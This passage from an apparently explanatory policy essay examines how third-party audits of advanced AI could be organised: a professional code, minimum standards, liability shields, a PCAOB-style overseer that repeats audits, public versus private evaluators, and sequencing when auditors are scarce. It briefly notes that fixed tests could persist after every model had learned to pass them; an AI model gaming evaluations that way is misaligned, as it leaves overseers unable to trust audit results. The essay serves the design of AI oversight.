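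The government instead asked a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills auditors need and a description of the information they need from clients. A scheme to certify or register professionals could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. The model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for a field that also developed without them.

Accreditation has since moved faster than the new profession, although the government had considered it less ready. This progress is limited to accrediting organisations that certify AI management systems, probably because there is a finished standard for those systems but not for the skills of an AI auditor.

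Building a profession would help with the shortage of skilled people, and mapping the information auditors need could make deep access easier to negotiate. But a profession would do less to change the incentives of the firms that employ auditors. Vehicle inspectors in New York became more or less strict depending on which garage they worked in, and a certified AI auditor might likewise do shallow work for an employer that sells it. A code of ethics would need some way to punish employers as well as individual auditors.

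The government also announced an £11 million innovation fund for new methods of assessing highly capable AI, with a first round due in spring 2026. In the earlier worked example, the same money would pay nine specialist teams for about a year, but developing new methods may be a better use of it. A cheaper method lowers the cost of every later deep audit, whereas a subsidised team may have no customers when the subsidy ends.

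### How rules can make the market worse

A law can require a company to take a test even when no good test exists. The Center for Democracy & Technology published two articles on outside assessment in September 2026. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, ignore the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The other article, an overview of proposals, adds that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, and that experts don't agree on what the main risks are.

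An assurance system could end up protecting companies through legal immunity, since some proposals would shield a developer from lawsuits if it submits to an audit. In the earlier example, a deep evaluation saved a frontier developer $6 million on average by preventing a costly incident. If a shield removed the developer's share of that cost, the developer would save nothing by finding the fault and would want the cheapest audit that qualified. Brundage and colleagues likewise warn that a broad shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

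#### Minimum standards

In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland showed that banning work below a minimum standard can rescue a market in which customers can't judge quality. In the earlier example of five providers whose audits cost from £20,000 to £100,000, only the cheapest survived. If a regulator bans audits that cost less than £60,000 to carry out, the remaining three cost £80,000 on average. Clients will then pay up to 25% more than this average, or £100,000, so even the most thorough provider can stay in business.

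However, the ban also removes cheap audits that may have been the right choice for some clients. Leland found that a standard is more likely to help where customers care a great deal about quality, are not very sensitive to price and get little value from low-quality service, and where quality is cheap to provide. Frontier models fit most of this description, although deep evaluations are expensive. Software that books interview times doesn't, and its vendor might go without an audit if the only legal one cost £100,000.

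Leland also warned that a profession that sets its own standard may set it too high, because a high standard keeps out competitors. Suppose registration and its paperwork cost a provider £200,000 a year. That adds £1,000 per audit for a large firm with 200 clients, but £50,000 for a new specialist with four. The specialist may lose the work even if it is the better auditor. California's SB 813 has working groups that help identify safety standards. If established auditors dominate these groups, they could easily mistake their own way of working for the minimum that safety requires.

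Rules can also preserve methods that no longer work. A rule that named today's tests could oblige auditors to keep running them long after every model had learned to pass. Brundage and colleagues point out that standards usually take years to change, while AI systems can change within months. They recommend keeping an audit's goals fixed and letting its methods vary. For example, a rule that auditors must find most planted faults would remain useful when the tests change, as long as someone kept planting new kinds of fault.

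BSA, a trade association for software companies, opposed SB 813, saying that a state framework was premature while the field was still developing and that the bill did too little to make sure the designated organisations were competent. Both concerns are legitimate, even though BSA's members might well prefer to avoid audits. The state should wait or experiment if nobody knows what a good audit looks like, but it should make the requirements stricter if people do know and the bill doesn't demand it. The first problem seems more serious for tests of dangerous capabilities, and the second seems more serious for independence and record-keeping.

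### Who would audit the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit overseer for AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work, investigate failures and withdraw accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards, but the overseer could pay staff more than the government does and, they hope, react as quickly as a private company. They cite similar arrangements in American securities trading and the electricity grid.

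The most promising part of the proposal would let the overseer have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Suppose auditors complete 12 frontier audits a year and the overseer picks three at random to repeat. An auditor that did two of the 12 has a 45% chance of having at least one repeated. If repeating a shallow audit always exposes it, the yearly premium needed to keep that auditor honest is about £24,000 under the earlier reputation formula, compared with £556,000 when the chance of exposure is 2%. This approach suits a market with so few audits because the overseer can check a large share of them. But the second audits would require spare experts, whom the market lacks.

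The overseer would also need protection from the people it affects. Brundage and colleagues want much of its board to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, and funding could come from several sources, to keep any one government from capturing the overseer. The recent cuts at the PCAOB are a good argument for this design. But governments may disagree about which risks matter, and may refuse to let a shared body see models they consider vital to national security.

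Auditors also need some legal protection, because a developer's lawsuit over an honest but damaging report could ruin a small evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Without those conditions, the law would also protect careless auditors.

Legislation could take years. A cheaper first step, according to one proposal, is for donors, insurers and AI companies to pay for regular public reports on how many capable auditors exist, whether audit reports contain enough detail for someone to repeat the work, and how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This requires no new legal powers, but an AI company that paid for such a report would have an interest in its findings.

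### Should public bodies do the evaluating?

A government could also employ evaluators itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine regulated industries to see when governments do so. They rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors, including how uncertain its risks are, how much harm it could do to outsiders, how hard it is to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information is. They also estimated how many public staff work on audits and scaled those numbers to an American AI industry worth $25 billion.

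| Industry | Average rating | Public staff, scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft safety | 2.4 | 600–900 |
| Medical software | 2.3 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | No estimate |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | 250–400 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 | No estimate |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | Under 30 |
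| Company accounts | 1.4 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | Under 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7–2.9 | Unknown |

Public bodies tend to do more of the work themselves in industries with high ratings. In aviation they help develop the rules, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only oversees those auditors.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most sensitive tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals and concern national security. Private firms could check governance, security and ordinary model behaviour under public oversight. This division makes sense because a government evaluator doesn't need the developer's future business, and can hold a security clearance and have a legal right of access.

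The comparison is weaker support than it looks. Stein and colleagues say that they describe how industries are regulated and don't measure which arrangements work. Public involvement doesn't guarantee depth, either. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The range for advanced AI is also wide, with a low end between financial securities and power grids and a high end above nuclear plants.

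The staffing estimates are even rougher. The nuclear cybersecurity estimate scales up a group of about 40 people by a factor of more than 30. Because the method ties staff numbers to the industry's value, it would assign four times as many people to an AI industry worth $100 billion as to one worth $25 billion, even if both had the same number of developers. Stein and colleagues conclude more broadly that a large country would need hundreds of public auditors if the risks stay high, which is more plausible than any one figure in the table.

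### What to do first when auditors are scarce

The Illinois mandate has a fixed date, but there is no obvious supply of auditors to carry it out. Stein and colleagues assume that examining one model for a single threat could take up to a dozen people. If six developers each need a deep check on four threats every year, and each check takes 12 specialists three months, the 24 checks would occupy 72 specialists full time. With only 24 specialists, eight checks could be done properly, and signing off all 24 would mean giving each a third of the time it needs.

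The deadline still has value because with it, providers know that customers are coming. In a coordination trap, providers put off hiring until they are sure of demand, so postponing the audits could also delay the hiring of auditors. It would be better to keep the date and narrow the first audits to the most dangerous capabilities and the controls around them. The scope could widen as more teams qualified.

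Before then, someone has to write down what a deep audit must examine and what evidence the auditor must keep. This should come first because it needs few people and every other measure depends on it. Accreditors can't test providers, and public buyers can't specify a deep audit, until they agree on what it is. Illinois could improve its audits considerably just by requiring auditors to preserve their working papers and stating that auditors' access includes the model and the staff.

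The next step is to test providers on planted faults and publish the results. Government evaluators are well placed to build these tests because some already work with unreleased models. Public purchasers could then offer multi-year contracts to the providers that pass, so they can afford to hire. Money for training should come after those contracts, when trainees will have jobs to go to. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting from universities, where graduate students and researchers already have many of the technical skills.

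Licensing should come after the tests. If a state bars unlicensed auditors before it can recognise good ones, it will license those who are best at paperwork and may shut out the specialists it needs. Once several teams have passed the tests and the overseer can repeat some of their work, banning unproven auditors does little harm and makes it harder for a disgraced auditor to start again under another name.

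Public evaluators could then hand the more routine tests to private firms. Stein and colleagues report that in aviation, healthcare and several other fields, public bodies first learned from their access to companies, then wrote clearer guidelines, and over time left more of the auditing to private firms. This may take longer in AI because some tests will be out of date before the guidelines are finished.
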